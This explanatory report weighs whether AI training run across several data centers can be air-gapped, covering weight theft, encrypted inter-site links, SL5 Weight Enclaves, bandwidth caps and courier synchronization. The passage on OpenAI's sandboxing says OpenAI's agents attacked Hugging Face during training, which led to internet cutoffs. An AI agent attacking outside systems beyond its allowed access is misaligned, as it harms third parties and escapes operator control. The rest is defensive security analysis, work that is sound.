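# Air-gapping AI training that spans several data centers

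## What an air gap is and how one training run comes to span several sites

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from every outside network. Governments use air gaps to protect systems that hold classified information, and operators of critical infrastructure use them to protect control equipment. In recent years, security researchers and AI companies have argued over whether an air gap can also protect the training of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. This is hard because of the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. A run can use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and some companies spread the work over several data centers. Those data centers have to exchange data throughout the run, and each also needs power, spare parts, software and people from outside. Since an air gap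 means having no connections, it is not obvious what an air gap around such a run would be.

### Air gaps, private networks and sandboxes

Under a common US government definition, two systems are separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and any logical connection between them works only by hand. The definition comes from a 2015 glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, and CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, reprints it in its own list of terms. Data can still move between the systems on a disk that somebody carries across and is responsible for, but a program on one side cannot reach the other side by itself.

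The term "physical connection" suggests a cable, so it is unclear whether it covers radio. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set rules for web certificates, ran into this problem in 2022. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes two drafts from that discussion, both of which add wireless links to the connections that must be absent. The broad definition is the useful one for this report, so an air gap here means no network connection of any kind, by copper, fiber or radio, between the protected system and outside networks.

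This definition does not limit the size of the protected system. Two buildings on one guarded campus can share a network with an air gap around both. Two campuses in different states are harder to air-gap because the cable between them crosses land that the operator does not guard, often in ducts that someone else owns.

People also use the term for arrangements that keep a network connection. TechTarget's *Air gapping* lists "logical air gaps", in which encryption and access rules separate systems that share one network. A company that joins two campuses by private fiber and encrypts the traffic has a similar arrangement. The encryption prevents anyone who taps the cable from reading the traffic. This may be a very good private network, but it is not air-gapped, because the equipment at each end still accepts packets from outside the building. A flaw in that equipment, or a stolen key, could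 give an attacker a way in.

A sandbox without internet access is also different from an air gap. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning in October 2026 after barring internet access for frontier-model training. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives scores. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the models keep their tools and work with cached web pages. The change followed a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. After that attack, OpenAI had already paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. These rules restrict what the model can do. They don't necessarily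 hinder a thief who comes in through an administrator's account, and a cluster that follows them may still have many outside connections for its staff and management software.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls "airgap" "an underspecified term", with reason, since the word has so many meanings. OpenAI preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets AI systems work offline, apart from untrusted networks. That preference also suits a company whose product is an online service, and the same passage describes AI services as inherently connected.

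A data diode comes close to an air gap. It is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, typically because the sending side has only a light source and the receiving side has only a detector. It can be installed to let software and training data in and nothing out, or to let logs out and no commands in. The sending side gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so operators have to send data with enough redundancy to survive losses. A diode does not meet the 2015 definition because the transfer runs automatically. A single diode also cannot carry the exchange between training sites, because every site must both send and receive. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would allow that exchange, but they would also restore the two-way channel that a single diode prevents.

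### What needs protecting, and from whom

The first thing to protect is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes them as just files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the chips, power or research. Because the files are very large, a thief on the network has to move a great deal of data out, so a cap on outgoing data can help protect them. The cap will not stop the theft of algorithms, because a valuable training method may fit in a few pages of code or in an engineer's memory.

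An attacker can also do damage without taking anything. An intruder might ruin a run or plant a hidden behavior in the model by altering the training data or the numbers that the chips exchange. Such tampering could be difficult to notice. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes "silent data corruption", in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without any alert. Only some of these errors show up as spikes in the engineers' charts. Small deliberate errors could plausibly pass for hardware faults, though this is an inference from the hardware problem and not a documented attack.

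The usual scale for ranking attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop. Security Level 1 protects against amateurs, and Level 2 against opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state intelligence services, and Level 5, or SL5, their top-priority operations. The report describes the Level 5 attacker as roughly a thousand experts working for years, with a budget of up to a billion dollars and a state's existing infrastructure. The dispute over air gaps mostly concerns this last level, since few people would propose air-gapping a training cluster to stop a criminal gang.

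### How engineers divide the work of training

The largest models have trillions of weights, far more than one accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU) can hold. Engineers therefore split the job in several ways at once. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) lists four. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer among chips. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips. Expert parallelism spreads specialized sub-networks across chips, in models that use only a few of them at a time. Data parallelism makes several complete copies of the model and gives each a different share of the training data.

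Data parallelism suits long distances best. The other methods pass intermediate results back and forth in the middle of each calculation, whereas the copies in a data-parallel run can work alone for a while before they exchange anything. One step of an ordinary run, as Patel and colleagues lay it out, goes like this:

1. Every copy begins with identical weights and takes its own small batch of training data.
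2. Each copy processes its batch and computes a gradient, which is a correction to the weights with one number for each weight. The gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, to change each weight so that the model's error on that batch shrinks.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the same averaged correction, so all copies are identical again and the next step can start.

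In the simplest version, with $N$ copies, the new weights are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $w_t$ stands for the current weights, $g_i$ for the gradient from copy $i$, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the step. The sum over all copies is the reason for synchronization. If the copies never exchanged gradients, each would learn only from its own share of the data, and they would drift apart until the company had $N$ different models, each with a fraction of the intended training.

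When chips work in lockstep, they all wait for the slowest one. Patel and colleagues note that a single chip running 10 percent slow therefore slows the entire run by 10 percent. Distance adds to the wait. Araujo and colleagues measured about 5 to 6.5 microseconds for a small message to pass between two machines in one cluster. Light in fiber covers about 208,000 kilometers a second, so a message needs at least 5.4 milliseconds to travel 700 miles in a straight line, more than 800 times as long. Engineers can hide part of that delay by computing while data travels, and newer methods synchronize much less often. What an outside link exposes depends a good deal on how much data has to cross it and how often.

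Long runs also need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that before the network protocol that Araujo and colleagues describe was introduced, a single network failure often crashed a job and forced a restart from the last checkpoint.

If a company places data-parallel copies of a model at two sites, both sites hold the complete weights, and a thief could steal them from either one. Each checkpoint is another complete copy, already stored as files. The gradients are also sensitive, because someone who had one full checkpoint, knew the update rule and recorded every later averaged gradient could compute the later weights without breaking into the cluster again.

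### The record of multi-site runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. It defines distributed training as using physically distant pools of chips coordinated by one company, and decentralised training as using chips that a community contributes, with no one in charge. Only distributed training matters for air gaps, because nobody can isolate a network that anyone can join.

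Google's case is the oldest well-documented one. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models described training across several data centers, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, spoke of multiple sites with multiple clusters in each. Google grouped its own accelerators, called TPUs, into units of 4,096 and used data parallelism between the units, in synchronous steps like those above. Kryś and colleagues also list two other multi-site runs, Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, citing a 2025 statement from OpenAI for the latter. They add that outsiders don't know how far apart the data centers were in either case.

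That missing distance matters because an operator could conceivably patrol the whole cable route if "multiple sites" means buildings 15 miles apart, but could not patrol a cable across several states. Patel and colleagues, who are industry analysts, identified three Google sites about 15 miles from one another around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. Their map shows which sites Google could have joined together, but it does not establish which buildings trained which model. Not every frontier model is trained across several sites. Kryś and colleagues give Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of one trained in a single place.

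The most ambitious network that any company has publicly described is Microsoft's. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A dedicated fiber network, the AI Wide Area Network (AI WAN), connects them. Microsoft's late-2025 announcement of the link, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, says the company chose to spread out because of land and power.

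Microsoft's announcement says the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it newly built and some bought years earlier and repurposed. *Infinite scale*, Microsoft's companion post on the architecture, instead describes "over 120,000 new fiber miles" across the United States. Both figures are in fiber miles, which count every strand in a cable separately. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the network operator Zayo has 32 million fiber miles along 224,000 miles of route, or about 143 strands on average. At that ratio, Microsoft's total would cover about 840 miles of route, barely more than one trip from Wisconsin to Atlanta. Microsoft may well use fewer strands per route and cover much more ground, but the published figure isn't enough to determine the route length. Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told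 the company's Build conference in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, presumably per second. That figure is for the whole network, and neither Fairwater post gives the share that connects these two sites.

The evidence that one model has trained across the two sites at once is less clear than the publicity suggests. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, said of the system that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job", but Microsoft named no model. In the same announcement, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The Wisconsin site was also unfinished. *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that Microsoft declared it complete only in June 2026.

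"One job" could also mean something more modest. Microsoft points out that training now includes several tasks, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the AI WAN lets it assign different tasks to different places. Atlanta could produce practice data for a model whose weights change only in Wisconsin. The 700-mile link would then carry data and occasional copies of the weights, instead of gradients at every step.

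OpenAI's disclosures offer some evidence on whether it has run one training job across several sites, but they do not settle it. The company said in May 2026 that its new protocol runs in its largest training supercomputers, including one in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater machines. Araujo and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft, report a production pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs in a single cluster and another on 75,000 GPUs. They also state in one sentence that they use an extension of their addressing scheme for traffic between clusters, but they do not name a run that spanned two sites.

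Outside estimates cover the sites' scale but not their use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings, puts the computing equipment at 636 megawatts in Atlanta and 369 megawatts in Wisconsin, and expects Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. It marks OpenAI as a "likely" user of both.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, researchers from Ohio State University discussed "scale-across" networks, which join accelerators in different buildings, campuses or regions, at the Supercomputing 2026 conference. Google has introduced a network architecture called Virgo that treats a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for longer links. These are products and designs, and no company appears to have publicly stated by December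 2026 that a named model was trained synchronously over hundreds of miles.

Fairwater is not air-gapped. Microsoft describes the Atlanta site as connected to the Wisconsin site, to older AI supercomputers and to the wider Azure cloud, which serves outside customers. Its fiber is dedicated to AI traffic, which keeps that traffic fast, but dedicated fiber can still lead to a network with many other connections.

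### What crosses the boundary of a campus

A proposal for isolation has to deal with more than the fiber between sites. Even a campus that trained a model entirely alone would exchange a good deal with the outside:

- Training traffic, where a run spans sites: gradients or updated weights in both directions for as long as the run lasts, and checkpoints that the operator stores elsewhere in case of a failure.
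- Staff access. Researchers start, watch and correct runs from their offices. In 2024, in OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company described an arrangement in which staff connected through a virtual private network and outbound traffic could go only to approved destinations. Network engineers need access as well, and Araujo and colleagues write of very small teams that run the networks of several supercomputers.
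- Data and software. Training data, code, updates and firmware come in. Test results go out, and eventually so do the finished weights, if other data centers are to serve the model to customers.
- Facility telemetry, meaning readings from the power, cooling, fire and access systems, some of which go to vendors or to the electric utility. The tie to the grid can be close: Araujo and colleagues start large jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing it, and Microsoft relies on grid power in Atlanta to the point of leaving out on-site generation and backup power supplies for the GPUs.
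- Spare parts and technicians. New components arrive from many suppliers, and failed ones leave, some perhaps with data still on them. Technicians work on network links while a run is in progress, and Araujo and colleagues found that a repair to one link often disturbs its neighbors.

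## The case for one isolated network across several sites

A network can span a continent without connecting to the internet. The US government has run such networks for decades, and they are the main reason to think that a company could train one model in Wisconsin and Atlanta while keeping it isolated. On this view, distance matters much less than whether anyone outside the company's sites can read the traffic between them or send anything in. An operator that encrypts all data before it leaves a building, rejects every incoming packet that lacks a valid key, and builds no other connections has something close to a single isolated system spread across several buildings.

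People who call such a network air-gapped count all the sites as one system and treat the fiber between them as internal wiring. This is only reasonable if the encryption protects the fiber link as effectively as walls and guards protect the wiring inside a building.

### Classified networks and classified clouds

The US Defense and State Departments use the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) for information up to the Secret level. A separate network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), carries Top Secret material. Both use the same basic technology as the internet, and staff at many agencies use them for email and websites. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting classified US systems, uses both networks to provide classified risk assessments to government customers, according to *Capability Packages*, its public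 web page of approved security designs.

The government can protect the cables of such a network with a protected distribution system or with encryption. A protected distribution system uses conduits, alarms and inspections to guard the line well enough for it to carry unencrypted secrets. This works between neighboring buildings but would be prohibitively expensive over 700 miles. In its FAQ *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017), NSA sees a "strong business case" for replacing guarded lines with layered commercial encryption, although it leaves the decision to local policy and a cost analysis. So NSA already accepts, at least in some cases, that encryption can substitute for physical control of the route.

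Most of the publicly known compromises of JWICS came from people with authorized access. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of government documents that she could open as part of her job. In 2008, malware reached classified military networks after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a military laptop. Neither case involved breaking the encryption on a long-distance link. This favors the multi-site model only modestly, because leaks become public, whereas a foreign service that could read the traffic would keep quiet about it.

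Commercial companies also run isolated systems for the government. Amazon has operated a cloud region (a group of data centers managed as a unit) for Top Secret data since 2014 and opened a second in 2021, and Microsoft has comparable regions. Providers that handle Secret data for the Defense Department must meet a standard called Impact Level 6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a list of security rules for frontier AI development, starts from that standard, changing some rules and adding others. Classified regions are arguably a closer precedent than SIPRNet, since private firms build and staff them. They are good evidence that a company can operate an isolated cloud in more than one place. But the companies publish little about the traffic between these sites, so the regions are only weak evidence that a company could train a frontier model across two of them.

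### Red, gray and black networks

NSA has published a design for joining distant sites, the Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package, whose current version dates from March 2026. It is part of Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a program that lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products instead of devices built for the government. Speed is a large part of the appeal. NSA promises in its *CSfC Customer Handbook* that customers can field solutions in months rather than years.

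The package covers two or more networks of the same security level that have to communicate across a network nobody trusts. It uses colors for the state of the data. A packet from site A to site B travels as follows:

1. A computer at site A sends the packet over the red network, which carries unencrypted classified data and lies entirely within protected space.
2. At the edge of the red network, an inner encryptor encrypts the packet, including its internal addresses, and passes it to the gray network. This is a short stretch of network, also under the owner's control, where data has one layer of encryption.
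3. An outer encryptor with its own keys adds a second layer and sends the result to the black network. The carrier's fiber and switches belong to the black network, and classified data there always has both layers.
4. At site B, the outer encryptor discards anything that fails its check for a valid key and removes its layer from the rest. The inner encryptor does the same with the second layer, and the packet arrives on site B's red network.

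A carrier's technician or a spy with a tap on the cable can see ciphertext, the addresses of the outer devices, and the size and timing of the packets. Someone who injects packets into the line can make the outer encryptor spend time processing them, but cannot get anything past it if it works correctly.

Each layer can use either IPsec or MACsec, two common protocols. IPsec protects internet packets, which can then cross any number of intermediate networks. MACsec works one level lower, on the Ethernet frames that pass between two pieces of network equipment, and suits fast links between fixed points. NSA also publishes an annex for large organizations on managing the gray networks of many sites from a central location. Central management requires fewer staff, but an intruder at that location might be able to tamper with the outer layer at every site.

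The reason for two layers is that NSA does not trust any single commercial product to be free of flaws. A programming error, a wrong setting or a backdoor from the factory could defeat one encryptor. If the other comes from a different company and uses different keys, the attacker needs a second, unrelated success. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that an attacker can defeat each layer by itself, and $c$ the chance of a shared weakness that defeats both together. The chance of reading the traffic is then

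$$P = c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2$$

If an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking each layer (an invented figure) and the layers share no weakness, the attacker breaks both 1 time in 400. Adding a 1 in 50 chance of a shared weakness that defeats both layers raises the overall chance to about 1 in 45. Most of the benefit of the second layer therefore depends on how independent the two are. Two brands of encryptor might contain the same chip or the same open-source software, and the same administrator might make the same mistake when configuring both.

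### The SL5 Network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI companies. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, describes an "SL5 Network" on which a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models. The network has no external connections and no publicly accessible systems, but it can cover several data centers and remote offices, possibly including one in San Francisco.

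The company places at least two inline network encryptors, from different manufacturers, in series at every connection between facilities. Each encryptor needs a partner at the far end to decrypt its traffic, so one link takes at least four devices. Their cryptographic components must pass the US government's FIPS 140-3 tests at Level 3 or higher, which includes protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues take the idea of two suppliers, called the "Rule of Two", from NSA. They define different suppliers as different manufacturers, which is weaker than the independence in the calculation above, because two manufacturers can buy the same parts. They also repeat a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that more diverse equipment is harder to manage and can lead to mistakes.

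The encryptors protect only the links, so the draft protects the ends with rules borrowed from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the secure rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. All SL5 Network hardware, and every place where staff can access the network, must be inside a "Red Zone", a physical area built to an applicable subset of those rules. No wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing equipment may operate there, and the entrances have double doors that stop one person from following another in. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and even they may not work alone. A researcher in San Francisco would leave her phone outside and work at a wired terminal on a network that reaches a data center in another state. Training data from outside would wait in a separate staging area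 until software and human reviewers had checked it for malicious content.

Isolation is very inconvenient for a company that sells an online service, but Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company's best models to produce more value through internal use than through sales to customers, and those models would be useful without internet access. If the company also sells access to a model, though, it has to keep a copy of the weights on connected servers. The isolated network then protects only the company's research and the models it has not yet released.

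The draft also stops short of the full multi-site design. It keeps the weights in Weight Enclaves, each confined to one facility, and forbids direct network links between them. This rules out synchronized copies of a protected model at several sites, although researchers, code and experiments can still be spread over the SL5 Network. Anyone who wants to train such a model across Wisconsin and Atlanta on an isolated network has to trust encrypted links more than Thiergart and colleagues do, since they list the security of long links between enclaves as an open question.

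### Advocates and practitioners

The main public advocate of an isolated network over many sites is the SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft. It began work in March 2025 and has consulted about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, lists the team in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and its chief executive, Philip Reiner, co-wrote the draft. The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at NSA, with a note that contributing does not mean endorsing everything in the document.

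The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to isolate their training now. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new hardware. According to a staff profile published by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies.

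NSA, the military and the operators of classified clouds run isolated networks across several sites, but as far as their public documents show, they don't recommend this for commercial AI training. AI companies have helped with the draft, but none appears to have announced that it trains a frontier model on such a network. Governments have long used the general method, but the full version of the position, with weights synchronized over encrypted links between isolated sites, has no prominent public advocate.

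### Where the precedent may not carry over

Classified networks mainly carry people's work, such as messages, documents, images and video. A training link might have to carry gradients for a model with trillions of weights, repeatedly for months, and government-approved encryptors may not be fast enough for this. On SIPRNet, an unexplained transfer of several terabytes from an office network could well lead someone to investigate. A transfer that size would be much harder to notice in training traffic. If Microsoft's figure of 400 terabits per second is right for its whole AI network, that network would carry the same amount of data in about a tenth of a second.

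A private company also can't copy everything that makes the government's links trustworthy. NSA publishes the Multi-Site Connectivity package, so anyone can follow the design, but a company that builds it alone would lack NSA's oversight. The program serves government clients, who must register with NSA every solution that protects their classified systems, usually renew the registration each year, and go through a special review if they depart from the design. Approved vendors sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The risk assessment that describes the package's remaining weaknesses is classified. Thiergart and colleagues point out a similar gap in equipment, since encryptors with NSA's Type 1 certification meet a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 but are available only to the government and its contractors. They suggest that Type 1 devices may be preferable if the government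 cooperates.

Staffing is probably harder to fix than equipment. Government investigators can use records that a private employer can't see, and someone who leaks classified information risks prison under laws written for that purpose. The SL5 draft sets out five vetting levels, with interviews, continuous monitoring and restrictions after employment. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest feasible private substitute, but they leave open whether it is enough and whether companies will need classified contracts or new legislation. Even a government clearance did not stop Manning from leaking. Every office on a shared network adds people and entrances, so a company that spreads out has to maintain the same discipline at every site, including those where staff are used to working with open laptops and software from the internet.

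The value of the target could also weaken the precedent. Someone who steals from a classified network usually gets only the files that one account can open, while someone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the whole model. That gives a state reason to concentrate its best people and rarest tools on one company's links and staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attack methods, so we should not expect isolation alone to stop such an attacker. A defender of the multi-site model can reply that JWICS also carries secrets that foreign intelligence services value highly, and that the US government still chose to connect its sites. That reply has some force, but the choice shows only that the government found the risk acceptable for work it could not do from one place. It does not show that the links have held, and a company that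 could train on a single campus might weigh the same risk differently.

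## The case for keeping the weights in one facility

Thiergart and colleagues trust encrypted links with most of a company's research but keep its most valuable weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each stay within a single facility. The argument for this is mostly about size. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while most of what has to leave an enclave, such as answers and test results, takes up far less space. A company can therefore make the outgoing connection too slow for anyone to steal the weights in a reasonable time. It can't do that if the same connection has to carry training traffic to another site.

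### The Weight Enclave rule

The draft sorts systems by whether they need direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running a trained model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) all need it, so they take place in an enclave. Research experiments run by AI models stay outside, in the wider SL5 Network, as do less sensitive models. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Its accelerators encrypt the data they send to one another, and shielded racks keep stray radio emissions from leaking data.

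Thiergart and colleagues let a company have several enclaves at different facilities, which would also give it somewhere to keep a backup. But no direct network link may join the enclaves, and data can leave each one only through hardware that limits the rate. Staff who need to send more than the limit allows must copy the data to encrypted storage media and carry it. Smaller transfers can apparently go between enclaves through the wider network. The draft gives no figure for the limit, which each company sets based on the size of the model and how long it wants a theft to take.

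Researchers do not have to live near the weights. Thiergart (2025) warned in the talk *Security* that moving frontier engineers to data centers in the desert would be extremely hard because none of them want to go. Under the rule, they can stay in San Francisco and send signed code to a distant enclave, but they can no longer log in and try things when a run goes wrong.

### What a cap on outgoing data can and can't do

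Very slow connections make large thefts impractical. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits per second. Firewalls and monitoring software have to distinguish a thief's traffic from legitimate traffic, and a state may know a flaw that defeats them. A hardware cap on bandwidth slows all traffic equally, so it still works when nobody has noticed the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues regard it as the last defense if the others fail.

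A training link between sites removes the protection of a tight cap on outgoing data. In the simplest kind of data parallelism, each exchange is about as large as the model itself, so a cap that made theft take a year would also make a single uncompressed exchange take about a year. The operator has to allow far more bandwidth, and the security of the weights then depends on the encryptors, their keys and the software at both ends. An intruder who controls that equipment can copy a model at the link's full speed. Someone who is already recording the fiber traffic may only need the keys, and a typical key is 32 bytes, small enough to send out under any usable cap.

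People who want to prevent training have noticed the same conflict. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into small "pods" and throttling the traffic between them, so that a much larger frontier model would cost too much to train there. A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, which concerns verification of international AI agreements, calls training across data centers "a tricky edge case", citing the enormous bandwidth and the difficulty of securing the links.

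Instead of keeping a complete copy at each site, a company might split the model, with half the layers in Wisconsin and half in Atlanta, so that a thief at one site would get only half of it. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes data parallelism as "nearly free" to add, whereas splitting a model by layers needs careful scheduling. The two halves would also have to exchange results within every training step, which requires the kind of link that the rule forbids.

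Even inside one facility, the cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls if that stops being true. They suggest ways to keep the outgoing traffic small, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. An enclave could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, for weaker models outside to carry out. Even so, a rival who collected enough answers could use them to train an imitation, so the draft treats a model's outputs as sensitive too.

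An outbound cap also does little to protect algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) concludes that protecting algorithmic ideas from the most capable states could also require isolated facilities, along with restrictions on remote work and travel. A company that isolated only its weights would leave many of those ideas in its offices. The cap doesn't prevent sabotage either, because poisoned data and malicious code come in from outside.

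### One building or one campus

It is unclear how large a "facility" may be. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It is harder to tell whether one enclave could cover several buildings. Their Red Zones, the secure areas that contain all SL5 equipment, must have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, which suggests that two buildings would normally be two separate enclosures. But the draft also requires guarded conduit for enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, and specifically mentions encrypted connections between buildings. Those connections might join two halves of an enclave or only connect an enclave to an office next door.

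The security argument also holds for a campus if every fast connection stays on guarded ground. The company can guard the short lines between its buildings and apply the cap where data leaves the campus. A campus still has more entrances and staff than a single building, and its buildings may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate such shared systems as another open question.

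If "facility" means one building, a company with a gigawatt campus can't spread a single synchronized run across its adjacent buildings. If it means a whole campus, the company can do that, but it still can't link a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, and the run is limited to the power available at one location.

### Synchronizing by courier

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under their rule, or may require methods quite different from today's. They are also unsure whether the rule needs to be this strict. They ask for evidence on whether several encryptors in series can protect a long link against a state, and say the answer could change their requirements. If nobody can secure such links, they expect the need for physical transfers to severely limit or prevent distributed training. The one possible workaround they give, which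 they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

A rough calculation suggests that transporting the data between sites would take much longer than copying it to a drive. Suppose two sites 700 miles apart train copies of a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes, which would fit on one large solid-state drive. Filling the drive at 5 gigabytes per second would take about seven minutes. A chartered plane might get it from door to door in five hours, and checking and loading might take another hour. By road, at 60 miles per hour, the journey alone would take about 12 hours. These speeds and times are assumptions, but daily delivery would be possible unless they were badly wrong.

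Averaged over a day, the drive carries about 185 megabits per second, similar to a home internet connection. The operator could send the gradients uncompressed. This is a small advantage over slow network links, because the usual ways of compressing gradients make them less accurate, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains.

The long interval between exchanges is the real problem. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps before it hears from the other. Let $d_1$ be the typical gap between the two copies after one step apart, and $d_H$ the gap after $H$ steps. If the differences at each step are random and independent, they partly cancel, and

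$$d_H \approx \sqrt{H}\,d_1$$

After a day, the copies would be about 93 times as far apart as after one step, or 8,640 times if the differences always pointed the same way, perhaps because the two sites trained on different kinds of data. Neither estimate accounts for copies that have moved apart computing different gradients from the same data, which may push them further apart or pull them back together. If they have drifted far enough, averaging them could produce a model worse than either. The operator could limit the drift by taking smaller steps, but each site would then learn more slowly.

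Reinforcement learning looks more promising because a model may have to finish a long task before it gets a score. If each step took ten minutes, a site would complete only 144 a day, and the same estimates would put the gap at 12 to 144 times that of a single step. This may be why Thiergart and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for their example, though they cite no experiment showing that it would work.

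The second site could also produce only practice attempts, without updating the weights. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a small version of this, in which one trainer publishes new weights and a group of Macs downloads them and sends back attempts. No machine waits for another, but the attempts come from an older version of the model than the one in training, which is known as the "off-policy gap". With one flight a day, the second site's weights would be six hours old on arrival and thirty hours old just before the next delivery. The attempts would then have to travel back.

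Travel time also matters when both sites update the weights. They can either stop work until the drives arrive, losing about six hours a day, or continue and then have to merge corrections calculated from weights that neither site still uses.

Couriers create their own security problems. A 90-day run with daily exchanges in both directions would need 180 deliveries. A thief would have to take or copy a drive in person and also get its key, which is riskier for the thief than recording a cable from a distance. The receiving site has to load terabytes of numbers from outside into its most sensitive system every day. Malware can spread on portable drives, as it did in 2008 when a USB drive infected classified military networks.

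### RAND's design for trained models

Synchronization is not an issue once a model has finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect trained models at Security Level 5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that a break-in at one need not expose the rest, and uses data diodes to control data flow. RAND relies on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification, for the most critical components and the communication rules between parts.

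RAND maintains that proven technology is enough to build such a center now, but it advises starting with detailed design and prototyping. It recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

In their March 2026 presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, RAND's Steve Comer and the consultant William Young gave some of the reasoning behind such strict limits. They started with a generic data center and removed every step and feature it could do without. They settled on special-purpose equipment with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, for work that can tolerate delays and interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding security controls to a general-purpose data center. Thiergart (2025) similarly argued that every added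 complexity gives attackers more to exploit.

A training run is harder to air-gap than a finished model. A finished model's weights can go into a facility once and never need to come out, which suits a one-way connection. A training run changes the weights at every step and keeps saving checkpoints. Engineers may need to change the software during the run, and technicians have to replace broken parts. A run can survive interruptions, but thousands of expensive chips sit idle during them.

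A training facility could still borrow parts of the design, for example by bringing data in through a diode and letting results out through a slow channel. The system inside would be larger than an inference center's and change more often, so proving anything about it would be harder. Thiergart listed a radically simpler set of training software and hardware among the unsolved problems. In the meantime, a company could train a model in one enclave and, after the run, carry the weights on drives to inference centers elsewhere. Each center would need one delivery per finished model, compared with 180 for the 90-day run above.

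## The case for connected clusters with contained workloads

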